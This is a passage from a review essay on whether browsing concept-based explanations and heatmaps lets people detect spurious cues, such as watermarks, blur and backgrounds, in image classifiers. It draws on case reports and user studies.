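A viewer needs about 149 images for a 95% chance of seeing the cue. The table gives the same calculation for other cues, with a column for 50 images because ConceptExplainer analyses 50 by default.

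| Share of images with the cue | Chance of seeing it in 20 images | Chance of seeing it in 50 images | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 22% | 598 |

These are the chances that the cue appears on the screen, but a viewer may not notice it or may think it doesn't matter. One watermark among 20 zebras looks like an accident. If the viewer needs to see the cue twice before suspecting a pattern, the chance for a 2% cue falls from 33% to 6%.

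If none of 20 images drawn at random from a class has a watermark, the viewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of the class's images have one.

Even a cue this rare can affect the model, because networks can learn from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern to a handful of training images from one class. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than ten percentage points. With a strong noise pattern, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough to have a noticeable effect. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

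In CIFAR10, one of the datasets they used, each class has 5,000 training images. If three of them contain the pattern, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of those three only about 1.2% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing one, a viewer would have to look at more than 3,100 images.

These were small pictures with planted cues, and the networks learned small, localised patterns less readily than noise spread across the whole image. Yang and colleagues also mention an example from earlier research that was not planted. A face dataset included a photo of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the classifier trained on it became more likely to label anyone photographed against pink as Tony Blair.

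These figures assume that the tool picks images at random, but most tools don't. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 zebra photos by the model's confidence, and 20 of them show a fence. If fences make the model slightly less confident, all 20 could fall in the bottom half, and a viewer could look through the top 500 photos without seeing a fence. If fences make the model more confident, the first 20 photos could all show one. Ranking can therefore hide a rare cue or expose it, and the viewer doesn't know in advance which.

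Filters that tidy the display are more likely to hide rare cues than common ones. A cue found in 2% of a class's images appears, on average, in one of 50 sampled images. ACE originally discarded clusters that came from only a few photos, so it would probably have removed this cue before anyone saw it.

### When the strongest examples show only one meaning

A row of top-activating images can leave out weaker responses, as with the "banana" feature that also responds to ducks' bills. To measure how much of a neuron's effect such a row covers, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of a ResNet50 one at a time and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect. The top 100 accounted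 for 1.5%, and the top 10% of images for 31%.

Each of the 15 representative images contributes nearly nine times as much to the neuron's effect as an average image, but together they make up only 0.03% of the dataset, so a viewer who sees only them misses almost all of that effect. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. For another, "bird" would have been a fair description at every response strength, although the kind of bird varied.

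Lower-ranked images can also look different simply because a dataset contains a limited number of images of any one thing. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) found that its descriptions of neurons fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but that the top 1% and 5% began to include quite different things, which the paper attributes partly to this limit. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, exactly 0.1% of the total, so even if a neuron detected a single class perfectly, the images below the top 0.1% would be weaker, looser matches.

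Sparse autoencoders are supposed to give each feature a single meaning, but a feature's strongest examples can still hide part of what it responds to. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a feature in DINOv3, a recent vision model, whose strongest examples show tennis balls. They used an image generator to make pictures that activated the feature to different degrees. At lower activations, the pictures showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a clear ball. At the highest activations, the pictures consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. A viewer who saw only the strongest examples would call it a "tennis ball" feature and miss its response to courts.

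Zhou and colleagues chose this single case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such features are. The pictures also depend on the generator, which was trained on ImageNet and may have produced courts partly because tennis balls often appear on them.

Zhou and colleagues make a more general argument about how tools choose examples, treating thresholds and rankings separately. Some tools show images whose activation exceeds a fixed threshold. High activations are rare, so most of these images may be only just above it. Suppose 1,000 images activate a feature above 5, and the number falls tenfold with each further unit. Then 900 of the 1,000 lie between 5 and 6, and a random selection will consist mostly of weak examples. The selection will also be unstable, because raising the threshold to 6 would remove all 900.

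Tools that show the top-ranked images skip the weak examples, but they keep returning the same few extreme ones from a limited dataset, and these may not represent everything that activates the feature. The tennis ball illustrates this problem. Lowering the cutoff until courts appear would bring back the weak examples.

Zhou and colleagues propose weighting images by activation instead of cutting them off:

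$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

Here *p(x)* is how common an image is among natural images, *s(x)* is how strongly it activates the feature, and *β* controls how much the selection favours strong activations. *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Among images with activations above 5 in the example above, setting *β* to 1 would reduce the share between 5 and 6 from 90% to about 73%. Weak examples would still appear, but the selection would change gradually with *β*.

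The mathematics supports the claim about stability, but it is less clear that people would understand features better this way. In a small study, four people and two AI models rated the concepts in the generated pictures as clearer than those from two other methods of generating images. The study didn't include galleries of real photos, which most tools show.

Top-activating images can also suggest a wrong description. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated new pictures from descriptions of neurons and measured how often each neuron responded strongly. One neuron's top images had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", but it responded strongly to 98% of the new pictures of coats and only 26% of those of beards. Across a ResNet50's second-to-last layer, descriptions from six earlier methods had average rates of 45% to 58%. Ji and colleagues'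 own method reached 86%, but it had an advantage because it uses this test to reject bad descriptions. The image generator may also have caused some of the failures.

Gu and colleagues tested whether it helps to also show images that barely activate a feature. They gave an AI model examples of a feature and asked which of two new images would activate that feature more. The network's overall representations of the two images were similar, which made the task difficult, and guessing would have scored 50%. With DINOv3 on a set of bird photos, accuracy was 66.3% with the top images alone and 73.0% with low-activation images added. Accuracy also rose in the other seven combinations of dataset and network. Low-activation images would probably help people in the same way, because a viewer who sees white-tailed birds in both groups can rule out "white tail", but this experiment tested only an AI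 model.

### How much a reassuring display is worth

If a viewer looks through a class and finds nothing wrong, how much that should reassure them depends on how often a flawed model would have looked just as good. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 classifiers have a serious flaw, and the display looks reassuring for 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the flawed ones.

| | Sound | Flawed | Total |
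|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring display | 630 | 180 | 810 |
| Worrying display | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a classifier is flawed when its display looks reassuring:

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{reassuring}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.18}{0.81} \approx 0.22$$

The reassuring display is some evidence that the model is sound, because it lowers the viewer's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 30% to 22%. Most people would feel much more reassured than that after looking through dozens of sensible zebra pictures. For the estimate to fall to 5%, no more than 11% of flawed models could produce a reassuring display.

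Looking at more galleries may not help much either. Three reassuring galleries would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 11% if they were independent, but galleries drawn from the same zebra photos miss the same flaws. If the savannah classifier passes the first one, it will probably pass the others.

The 60% figure matters most here, and it must vary between tools and types of flaw. Many flawed models may plausibly look fine, since Rane and colleagues found only subtle and inconsistent differences between a clean model and a flawed one when they used older concept methods. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) also showed that people can manipulate a network so that its example images mislead viewers while its accuracy falls by less than 1%.

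The best argument for browsing is that it helps find problems. A clear anomaly can be strong evidence of a flaw even if its absence means little. Suppose a photographer's watermark appears among the top concepts for 20% of flawed classifiers and 1% of sound ones. Of the same 1,000 classifiers, 60 flawed and seven sound ones would show it. Seeing the watermark should therefore raise a viewer's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 90%, while not seeing it should lower the estimate only to about 26%.

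An anomaly is good evidence of a flaw only if sound models rarely produce it. Grass in the list of zebra concepts is much weaker evidence than a watermark, because a network that relies mainly on stripes may also give grass some weight. If a concept method exaggerates the importance of cues that merely appear alongside the real ones, even the watermark could be a false alarm. A viewer who finds a watermark therefore has good reason to remove it from some images and see whether the predictions change.

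## Case reports: what browsing has turned up in real classifiers

Several researchers have browsed real classifiers and published what they found. Some reported only what they saw, while others edited images or collected new ones to test their suspicions.

### Zebras and tiger cats in ConceptExplainer

Huang and colleagues demonstrated ConceptExplainer with three stories in which Michael, an invented user who is not an AI expert, uses it to examine GoogleNet. The screens came from the real system, but the researchers chose the classes and wrote Michael's conclusions. The stories therefore show what someone who knows where to look can find with the tool.

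In the first story, Michael opens the zebra class. The top three concepts show stripes, and the ones below them show noise and patches of desert and grassland. He concludes that GoogleNet recognises zebras much as he does. He then opens a zebra photo that the network classified as a llama. The zebras are tiny, and the main concepts present are grass and sky. Michael concludes that the network detected no stripes and relied on the background instead, and he sees the same pattern in several other mistakes.

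Both conclusions are plausible, but nothing in the story confirms them. TCAV scores don't reflect the size of each influence, so grassland could matter more than its rank suggests. Cropping the llama photo until the zebras filled the frame would have quickly tested whether their size caused the mistake.

Michael next looks at "tiger cat", a class of striped domestic cats that GoogleNet classifies badly. He opens 11 images that are labeled "tiger cat" in the dataset but that the network classifies as "tiger", and all 11 look like tigers to him. Most of the class's concepts have a negative influence, many are jumbles of patches with no common theme, and the lowest-ranked one is a pattern of tiger stripes. He concludes that ImageNet contains label errors and that GoogleNet has not learned a sensible concept of a tiger cat.

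The label errors are real, and two of the ten study participants noticed them without being asked about labels. One remarked that "real tigers are mislabeled as tiger cats". The other wondered why tiger stripes appeared among the tiger cat concepts, opened the images and found tigers. Browsing works best this way, when an odd concept leads the viewer to look for a problem and the images explain it. Dreyer and colleagues also found tigers among the class's training images when they examined a different network.

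Michael's explanation of the network's behaviour is less certain, because the display also fits another one. He thinks tiger stripes rank low because the tigers in the mislabelled photos are mostly small, so the network doesn't detect their stripes. The network may instead have seen most tiger stripes under the label "tiger" and learned to treat them as evidence against "tiger cat".

In the third story, Michael compares seven classes of vehicle and is surprised that windows and car sides rank above wheels. He also notices that an urban background counts towards most of the vehicles but not towards "jeep". In the jeep photos he finds deserts and woods but no city streets. This could explain the difference, although nobody tested it by putting a jeep in a city.

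### Blurred ties and missing helmets

Dreyer and colleagues browsed ImageNet's training images with PCX, which groups a class's images by the features that contributed to each prediction. They usually showed eight prototypes per class, each with six example images.

Some prototypes showed things that don't belong to the class. Those for "passenger car", which means a railway carriage, included buses and road cars. Those for "lacewing", a type of insect, included leopard lacewing butterflies, and those for "lynx" included domestic cats of the Blue Lynx Ragdoll variety. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that these errors arose because ImageNet's makers collected pictures by searching for the class names. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), an earlier review of the dataset, independently gives the example of a school bus labelled "passenger car".

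Other prototypes relied on features that the networks should not need. Some prototypes for "Windsor tie", "milk can" and "red-breasted merganser" (a duck) relied heavily on a feature that detects blur. Many training images for these classes have a low resolution, so blur had become a clue to the label. Dreyer and colleagues found a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset that one network had labelled "Windsor tie", with blur as the most relevant feature. This supports their conclusion, but it is only one picture. They could have tested it more thoroughly by blurring sharp photos of other objects and counting how many the network then labelled "Windsor tie".

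The class "pickelhaube" (a spiked German military helmet) had a prototype showing men in uniform with their heads outside the frame. For this prototype, the network relied on features for uniforms, and a feature for dome-like shapes contributed almost nothing. The cause was probably data augmentation, which includes cropping training images at random to add variety. Some crops removed the helmet but kept the label, so the network learned to predict the class from the uniform alone.

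This finding would be hard to make from the original photos, where the helmet may be clearly visible, so Dreyer and colleagues recommend inspecting the images after augmentation. Their relevance scores are good evidence that the network uses uniforms, but the team did not report testing it on soldiers without helmets.

They also found that the most characteristic feature of "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark spread across the whole image, so faint that they advise readers to view the figure digitally. A separate cluster of carton images contained cats sitting in boxes, and cat features made the network more confident that it was looking at a carton. A viewer would notice the cats much more easily than the watermark.

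### The horse watermark

The best-known example of a classifier using a watermark comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard dataset of 9,963 photos in 20 classes. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on it, a deep neural network and one that used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognised horses well.

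The researchers looked at heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the prediction. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. On some photos, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps had their strongest colours in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photo's source. The researchers then found such tags on about a fifth of the horse images in the dataset and on hardly any other images.

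They confirmed their suspicion by editing photos. Cutting the tag out of horse photos made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident, while the neural network's output barely changed. Pasting a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Before this, the tags had gone unnoticed in a widely used dataset, although they were not rare. If a fifth of the horse images have a tag, a random sample of 20 will include at least one about 99% of the time. So people who had looked at even a modest number of horse photos had almost certainly looked at one with a tag. They may not have noticed it, or they may have had no reason to think a line of small print mattered until the heatmaps connected it to the prediction.

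However, the researchers missed a flaw in the neural network when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding added to make each image square. In aeroplane images, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The researchers found the flaw only when software grouped similar heatmaps, and they confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, add that even when a model consistently uses a shortcut, an explanation may not reveal it in every image, so someone who checks only a few images could miss it.

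### Reviewing ImageNet class by class

Two research groups have made browsing systematic. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, began with 232 ImageNet classes, including those that several models classified most and least accurately. They used a robust ResNet-50, meaning one trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because neurons in robust networks often correspond to patterns people can recognise. For each class, they selected the five neurons that contributed most to the prediction on average.

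Crowd workers then judged each neuron from two panels. One panel showed the five images that most activated the neuron, out of those the network assigned to the class, along with heatmaps and altered versions that exaggerated the pattern the neuron responded to. The other showed the class name, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three ordinary examples. Five workers decided whether the pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and had to give reasons. If at least three chose a separate object or the background, the researchers counted the neuron as spurious. One such neuron responded to fingers in photos of the class "band aid".

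Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended this procedure to the other 768 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues also covered all 1,000, but replaced single neurons with combinations of neurons that capture how images within a class differ. For each combination, the viewer saw five training images, their heatmaps and a synthetic image of the pattern, generated from plain grey. The viewer marked a combination as spurious only if three things were true:

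- the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object;
- all five photos contained that same thing;
- the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas away from the class object.

A machine learning researcher made the first pass in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class, which is under five seconds for each of the ten combinations in a class. The researcher marked 337 combinations as spurious. A second person checked these and removed 15.

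| | Singla and Feizi | Singla and colleagues, including the earlier results | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Features reviewed per class | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Who judged them | Five crowd workers, by majority | Five crowd workers, by majority | One researcher, with a second checking the finds |
| Features marked spurious | 160 of 1,160 (14%) | 630 of 5,000 (13%) | 322 of 10,000 (3%) |
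| Classes with at least one | 93 | 357 | 233 |

The percentages differ partly because the groups were looking for different things. Singla and colleagues looked for any feature that tends to accompany the object without being part of it, while Neuhaus and colleagues looked for features that could trigger the prediction on their own. The choice of features also differed, so we can't tell from the table which viewers were more accurate.

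### Did the finds hold up?

A feature's five top-activating images can be misleading, so Singla and colleagues checked whether the pattern continued further down the ranking. For each feature, they took the 260 images of the class that activated it most and showed workers 15 of them, including the five with the weakest activations. Most workers agreed that the heatmaps focused on the same thing throughout for 96% of the features that belonged to the object and 87% of the spurious ones. For the other 83 of the 630 spurious features, the first five images may not have been a reliable guide.

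Singla and Feizi also tested whether spurious features affected an ordinary ResNet-50 that had not been used to find them. They added mild noise to the highlighted part of an image and measured how much accuracy fell. The network recognised drakes (male ducks) in 95.4% of clean images. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird reduced it by at most 4.6. The crowd workers had identified a serious problem that the class's high accuracy did not reveal.

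Across the 93 classes with a spurious feature, the researchers found 34 where noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy at least 20% more than noise on some feature of the object. This comparison is fairly lenient, because it requires only one influential spurious feature and one unimportant part of the object. The network could still have used a spurious feature in the other 59 classes, just less than it used the object, so those classes weren't necessarily false alarms.

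Neuhaus and colleagues tested the spurious features they had found on real photos that contained the feature but not the object. For each of 100 features, they selected 75 such photos from a collection of 9 million images. Classifiers labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some labelled a bee on a feeder as a hummingbird, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

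These photos prove that the cue alone can be enough, but they don't show how often it is, because the dataset includes only photos that fooled at least two of four classifiers. The dataset is more useful for comparing models. Neuhaus and colleagues calculated how often a model gave a higher class probability to a genuine test image than to a photo with only the cue. A perfect model would score 1. ConvNeXt-L, a newer network than ResNet-50, averaged 0.80 when trained on ImageNet-1k alone and 0.91 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes. Flagpoles and bookshops remained a problem even with the extra data.

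*Corner Cases* (2025) later detected the same kind of flaw with a different method. It painted the objects out of images and found that models could still recognise some classes, including gondolas. Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified houses and a river as the spurious cue for gondolas.

The two reviews also show that careful browsing can miss a flaw. Singla and colleagues' workers did not report the bird feeders, the graffiti or the koala's plants, although Neuhaus and colleagues found that the network the workers had examined was susceptible to all three. About 15% of the hummingbird training images clearly show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The workers missed this cue because the software showed them the top five neurons for the class, which all displayed similar images, and none isolated the feeder. Singla and Feizi had warned that five features might be too few,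 since they found more spurious features in fourth and fifth place than near the top.

### Dog sleds without sleds

In 15 classes, including "seat belt", the crowd workers judged all five features to be spurious. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) examined another such class, "dog sled", in a robust ResNet-50. Their tool needs no photos from the dataset. It adjusts the prompt for an image generator until the resulting pictures strongly activate a feature, and a language model then describes what the pictures have in common. None of the five most important features included a sled.

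Anyone browsing this class would reasonably suspect that the network recognises dog sleds from their surroundings. The generated pictures support the crowd workers' judgement because they come from the network rather than a selection of photos. *SpurLens* (2025) also lists snow, goggles and jackets as spurious cues for dog sleds in multimodal language models, so the problem may not be limited to one type of model.

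But the network may still respond to sleds, because the layer has 2,048 neurons and one outside the top five could detect them. Carnemolla and colleagues did not report testing the network on snowy scenes with the sled removed, or on sleds in a museum.

### Faults in the data and faults in the model

A browsing check can reveal a problem without showing whether the dataset or the classifier is at fault. The 11 "mistakes" in GoogleNet's tiger cat class were correct predictions on mislabeled images. Kisel and colleagues describe other faults in ImageNet that can make a sound model look bad, including overlapping classes (such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses"), duplicate images, and differences between the training and test images.

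Many images also contain objects from several ImageNet classes but have only one label. Volkov and colleagues found this in 33.3% of the validation images, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found it in roughly 40% of the images from 625 classes. If a photo of a desk and a keyboard is labelled only "desk", a model that answers "keyboard" gets a cross in ConceptExplainer's matrix even though its answer is correct.

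Label errors are especially common among the images that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that are difficult for classifiers. It estimates that 36% have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for errors that the checks missed, compared with about 12% in ImageNet's validation set. It therefore helps to check the labels on a model's most confident mistakes before concluding that the model is wrong.

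A model can also learn the errors in its training labels. When Dreyer and colleagues examined an orange tiger cat that ResNet-18 had classified correctly, the closest prototype was a tiger. The network had learned the class as it was labeled, with tigers included. This may also explain why correcting the validation labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet's labels, but by 5–6% for multimodal language models. Models trained on the faulty labels probably repeat some of the same errors, which no longer count as correct once the validation labels are fixed.

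The horse tags show that a classifier may not rely on a cue in its training data. Both classifiers learned from the same photos, but only one relied on the tags. With bird feeders, by contrast, networks of several different designs made the same mistake. Neuhaus and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the training set, but the networks are still faulty for a user who needs to tell hummingbirds from feeders.

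Even when a model does use a feature outside the object, this may not be a fault. Singla and colleagues count the flame as spurious for "matchstick", but they point out that a bright flame can hide the match, and in that case the flame is good evidence that a match is there. They also found that a single feature, probably for mountains, was spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but essential for "volcano", so judging whether the network should use a feature requires knowing the class.

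### What the cases leave uncounted

These cases show that browsing sometimes finds real problems. The strongest are the horse tags, the drake's water and the hummingbird's feeder. In each, people looked at images and explanations, suspected a specific cue, and then confirmed it with edited or new photos. The blur in "Windsor tie" has weaker support, and the only evidence for the explanation of the misclassified zebras is the display itself.

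These cases do not show how often browsing misses a problem. We know it missed the aeroplane padding and the bird feeders only because a second method happened to find them. Neuhaus and colleagues tested 100 features that their viewers had marked as spurious, but did not run the same test on the 9,678 features that the viewers had passed, or on the 767 classes where the viewers had found no spurious features.

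The rate of false alarms is just as uncertain. Researchers publish their most striking examples, and a suspicious concept that turned out to be harmless makes a poor illustration. The rate can't be calculated from the 100 tested features either, because the researchers chose which ones to test and kept only photos that fooled the classifiers. To measure how often viewers miss flaws or raise false alarms, researchers need to know which classifiers are flawed before the viewers start looking.

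## Experiments with classifiers built to have a known flaw

Researchers can be sure which classifiers are flawed if they build the flaws themselves. They plant a cue in the training images of one class, such as a hospital's tag on every X-ray from a certain age group, and train a network on these images along with the other classes. They then check that the network relies on the cue, since networks sometimes ignore one, as the network trained on the tagged horse photos did. If it does, they generate explanations and test whether these reveal the flaw. Some experiments also include a normal network to check that the method doesn't make every network look suspicious.

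### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, applied this design to three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. They gave images in one class a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, this class was "pre-puberty".

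To measure how much a network relied on a cue, they took images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. They added the cue and counted how many of these images the network moved to the cue's class. The result is the *spurious score*:

$$\text{Spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the class that the network predicts for image *x*, *c* is the cue, and *j* is the class that had the cue in training. If adding a tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 900 of 1,000 X-rays, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. A network with a score of 0.4 would count as neither, although it could be dangerous in a hospital. Their results therefore concern networks whose predictions depend almost entirely on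 a cue.

For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that matter for judging age, including the wrist and the finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues used these regions and the planted cues as concepts for TCAV, which measures how consistently a concept raises the class score. The TCAV scores exposed the networks that relied on the tag or the stripes, but not the ones that relied on blur, even though the researchers knew to test for it.

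A person who doesn't know about the tag would not supply it as a concept. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations of flawed and normal networks on ordinary images without the cue. They call the similarity between the two sets of explanations the *cause-for-concern measure*. If it is high, the flawed network's explanations give the user little reason to worry. With TCAV, the scores of the ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between flawed and normal networks, whichever cue they had planted. The test could have missed a difference, especially with so few concepts, but a network that depends on a hospital tag could plausibly produce a reassuring list of concepts such as wrists and finger joints.

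Heatmaps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged images to a normal network, the heatmaps partly highlighted the tag, although the network hardly used it. TCAV was less prone to this problem.

### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether people could detect the flaws. Their 200 participants included 51 machine learning researchers and practitioners, and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. Participants examined dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, but not the other.

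Three of the four displays showed explanations, in the form of heatmaps, TCAV scores or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The fourth, a control, showed only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Display | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
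| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People rejected the flawed networks only when they had both TCAV scores and a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that even this combination works only for visible cues.

Among people who weren't warned, those who saw any of the three explanations gave the flawed networks a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The warning lowered the TCAV group's ratings of both networks by one point, so the gap between normal and flawed was one point with or without it. The warning may therefore have made people stricter instead of better at telling the networks apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. In the control group, people who were warned preferred the flawed networks to the normal ones.

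A deployment rating is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found a flaw. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have noticed the cue and given a 3 anyway.

### From supplied concepts to discovered ones

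These results apply only partly to a browsing check, because Adebayo and colleagues supplied the concepts themselves. ConceptExplainer finds concepts automatically with ACE, so in principle it could list a tag even if nobody had suspected it beforehand.

Adebayo and colleagues ran ACE's segmentation step on their images with planted cues. It isolated the tag as a separate segment in only 25% of the images they tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur. At that rate, if ConceptExplainer sampled 50 tagged images, about 12 would yield a clean tag segment. Even if each of those images yielded three, tag segments would make up only about 0.5% of the roughly 7,250 segments. The clustering could easily merge them with other small patches, although a flawed network might respond to the tag distinctively enough to keep them separate.

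But a person browsing has an advantage over the user in the cause-for-concern comparison, who sees only images without the cue. If the tool shows training images and every "pre-puberty" X-ray has a tag, the tag appears throughout the gallery. The viewer still has to realise that the tag matters, and people who looked at the tagged horse photos apparently did not.

### A plain grid of images against discovered concepts

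Sixt and colleagues came closer to testing browsing itself. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, each made of eight blocks. "Stretchy" has its legs spread outwards, while "Peeky" has one pair tucked inwards. When the legs were ambiguous, red animals were more likely to be Stretchies and blue ones Peekies. Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

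The researchers changed one property at a time to find out what their network used. Changing the legs reversed its answer in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the animal's colour, 3.9% for the shape of the blocks and 2.6% for the background. The background's effect had no consistent direction, whereas colour and shape pushed the network towards a particular animal. These cues were much weaker than those in Adebayo and colleagues' flawed networks.

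In the main study, 240 people looked for the biases using one of three displays, each with the same number of images:

- a plain grid of 50 pictures, arranged in five columns from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other;
- rows of five example pictures for each automatically discovered concept, with the relevant regions highlighted;
- rows in which one picture gradually changed until the network gave the other answer.

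Participants then rated each property as relevant or irrelevant to the network. People with the plain grid did better than people with the concepts. The gradually changing pictures were about as useful as the grid overall, although they helped people identify some properties more accurately.

This weakens the case for concept lists, since the grid contained no explanation. But the grid had the advantage of covering the full range of the network's confidence for both animals, so a viewer could see colour change from one side to the other, whereas ConceptExplainer's concept list shows one class at a time. The discovered concepts were also only weakly related to the network's answers, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.34, so a better extraction method might have improved the results.

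Many people who used the grid still missed a bias. In *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier report on the same kind of pictures, 30 people used a simple display of examples. Of these, 83% recognised that the network used the position of the limbs, but only 43% found a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias. 10% and 17% failed to rule out two properties that the network did not use. These rates are close to those in the earlier Bayes example, where 60% of flawed classifiers and 90% of sound ones looked reassuring. The match is partly luck, because the test counted answers about single properties and the example counted whole classifiers.

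### Predicting a biased network's answers

Explanations helped more in a different kind of task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured how well people understood a network by asking them to predict its output. They trained InceptionV1 (GoogleNet) on biased photos of huskies and wolves, so that it relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass instead of the animal.

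Participants studied five photos with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photos. They did this three times with different photos. Explanations appeared only during the study phase. Half of the network's answers were wrong, so a person who named the correct animal each time would score 50%. The results come from 242 people, about 30 for each display. In the published instructions, which are for a parallel task with foxes, participants were told that the AI made mistakes and that they should work out what drove its answers, but no specific flaw was described.

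People who saw only photos and answers averaged 62%. The average was 82% with Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps. Two other heatmap methods also helped significantly, while three did not. A control group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the network scored slightly worse than people who saw no heatmap, so the improvement did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

Fel and colleagues later used the same procedure to test CRAFT and ACE. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds. The leaf task used a network that separated two plant families laypeople find hard to tell apart. The fox task had no planted flaw and used the ordinary mistakes of a ResNet50.

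| Display during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and answers only | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| ACE concepts | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT concepts | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT concepts with maps of their locations | 94% | 86% | 52% |

The husky result is good evidence that ordinary people can discover a visible cue from concepts without anyone naming it. People would struggle to reach 94% accuracy without noticing the backgrounds. But the method matters, since ACE, which supplies ConceptExplainer's concepts, raised accuracy by only 9 percentage points, while CRAFT's concepts raised it by 23 and its location maps added about 10 more. Fel and colleagues appear to have reused the earlier study's figures for heatmaps and for photos alone, so differences between the groups of participants could explain part of the gap.

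None of the displays improved on photos and answers alone in the fox task, and people shown ACE concepts scored 13 points lower. Colin and colleagues plausibly suggest that heatmaps failed because red foxes and kit foxes look alike in the regions that heatmaps highlight. Knowing that the network relies on the ears doesn't tell a person which feature of the ears it uses. CRAFT, which was meant to supply this information, didn't help either. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to define and might lead to confirmation bias. A viewer who sees a cluster of fox ears may choose a description that fits what they already believe.

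Fel (2024) later concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, that heatmaps are sufficient for finding biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. The table suggests that this also applies to concepts, though with only three tasks it is hard to know where the boundary between simple and complex lies.

Automated tests cannot replace these experiments with people. Colin and colleagues found that heatmap methods with high faithfulness scores, which measure how accurately a method identifies the pixels that affect the classifier's answer, were not reliably more useful to people.

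### When a machine reads the explanations

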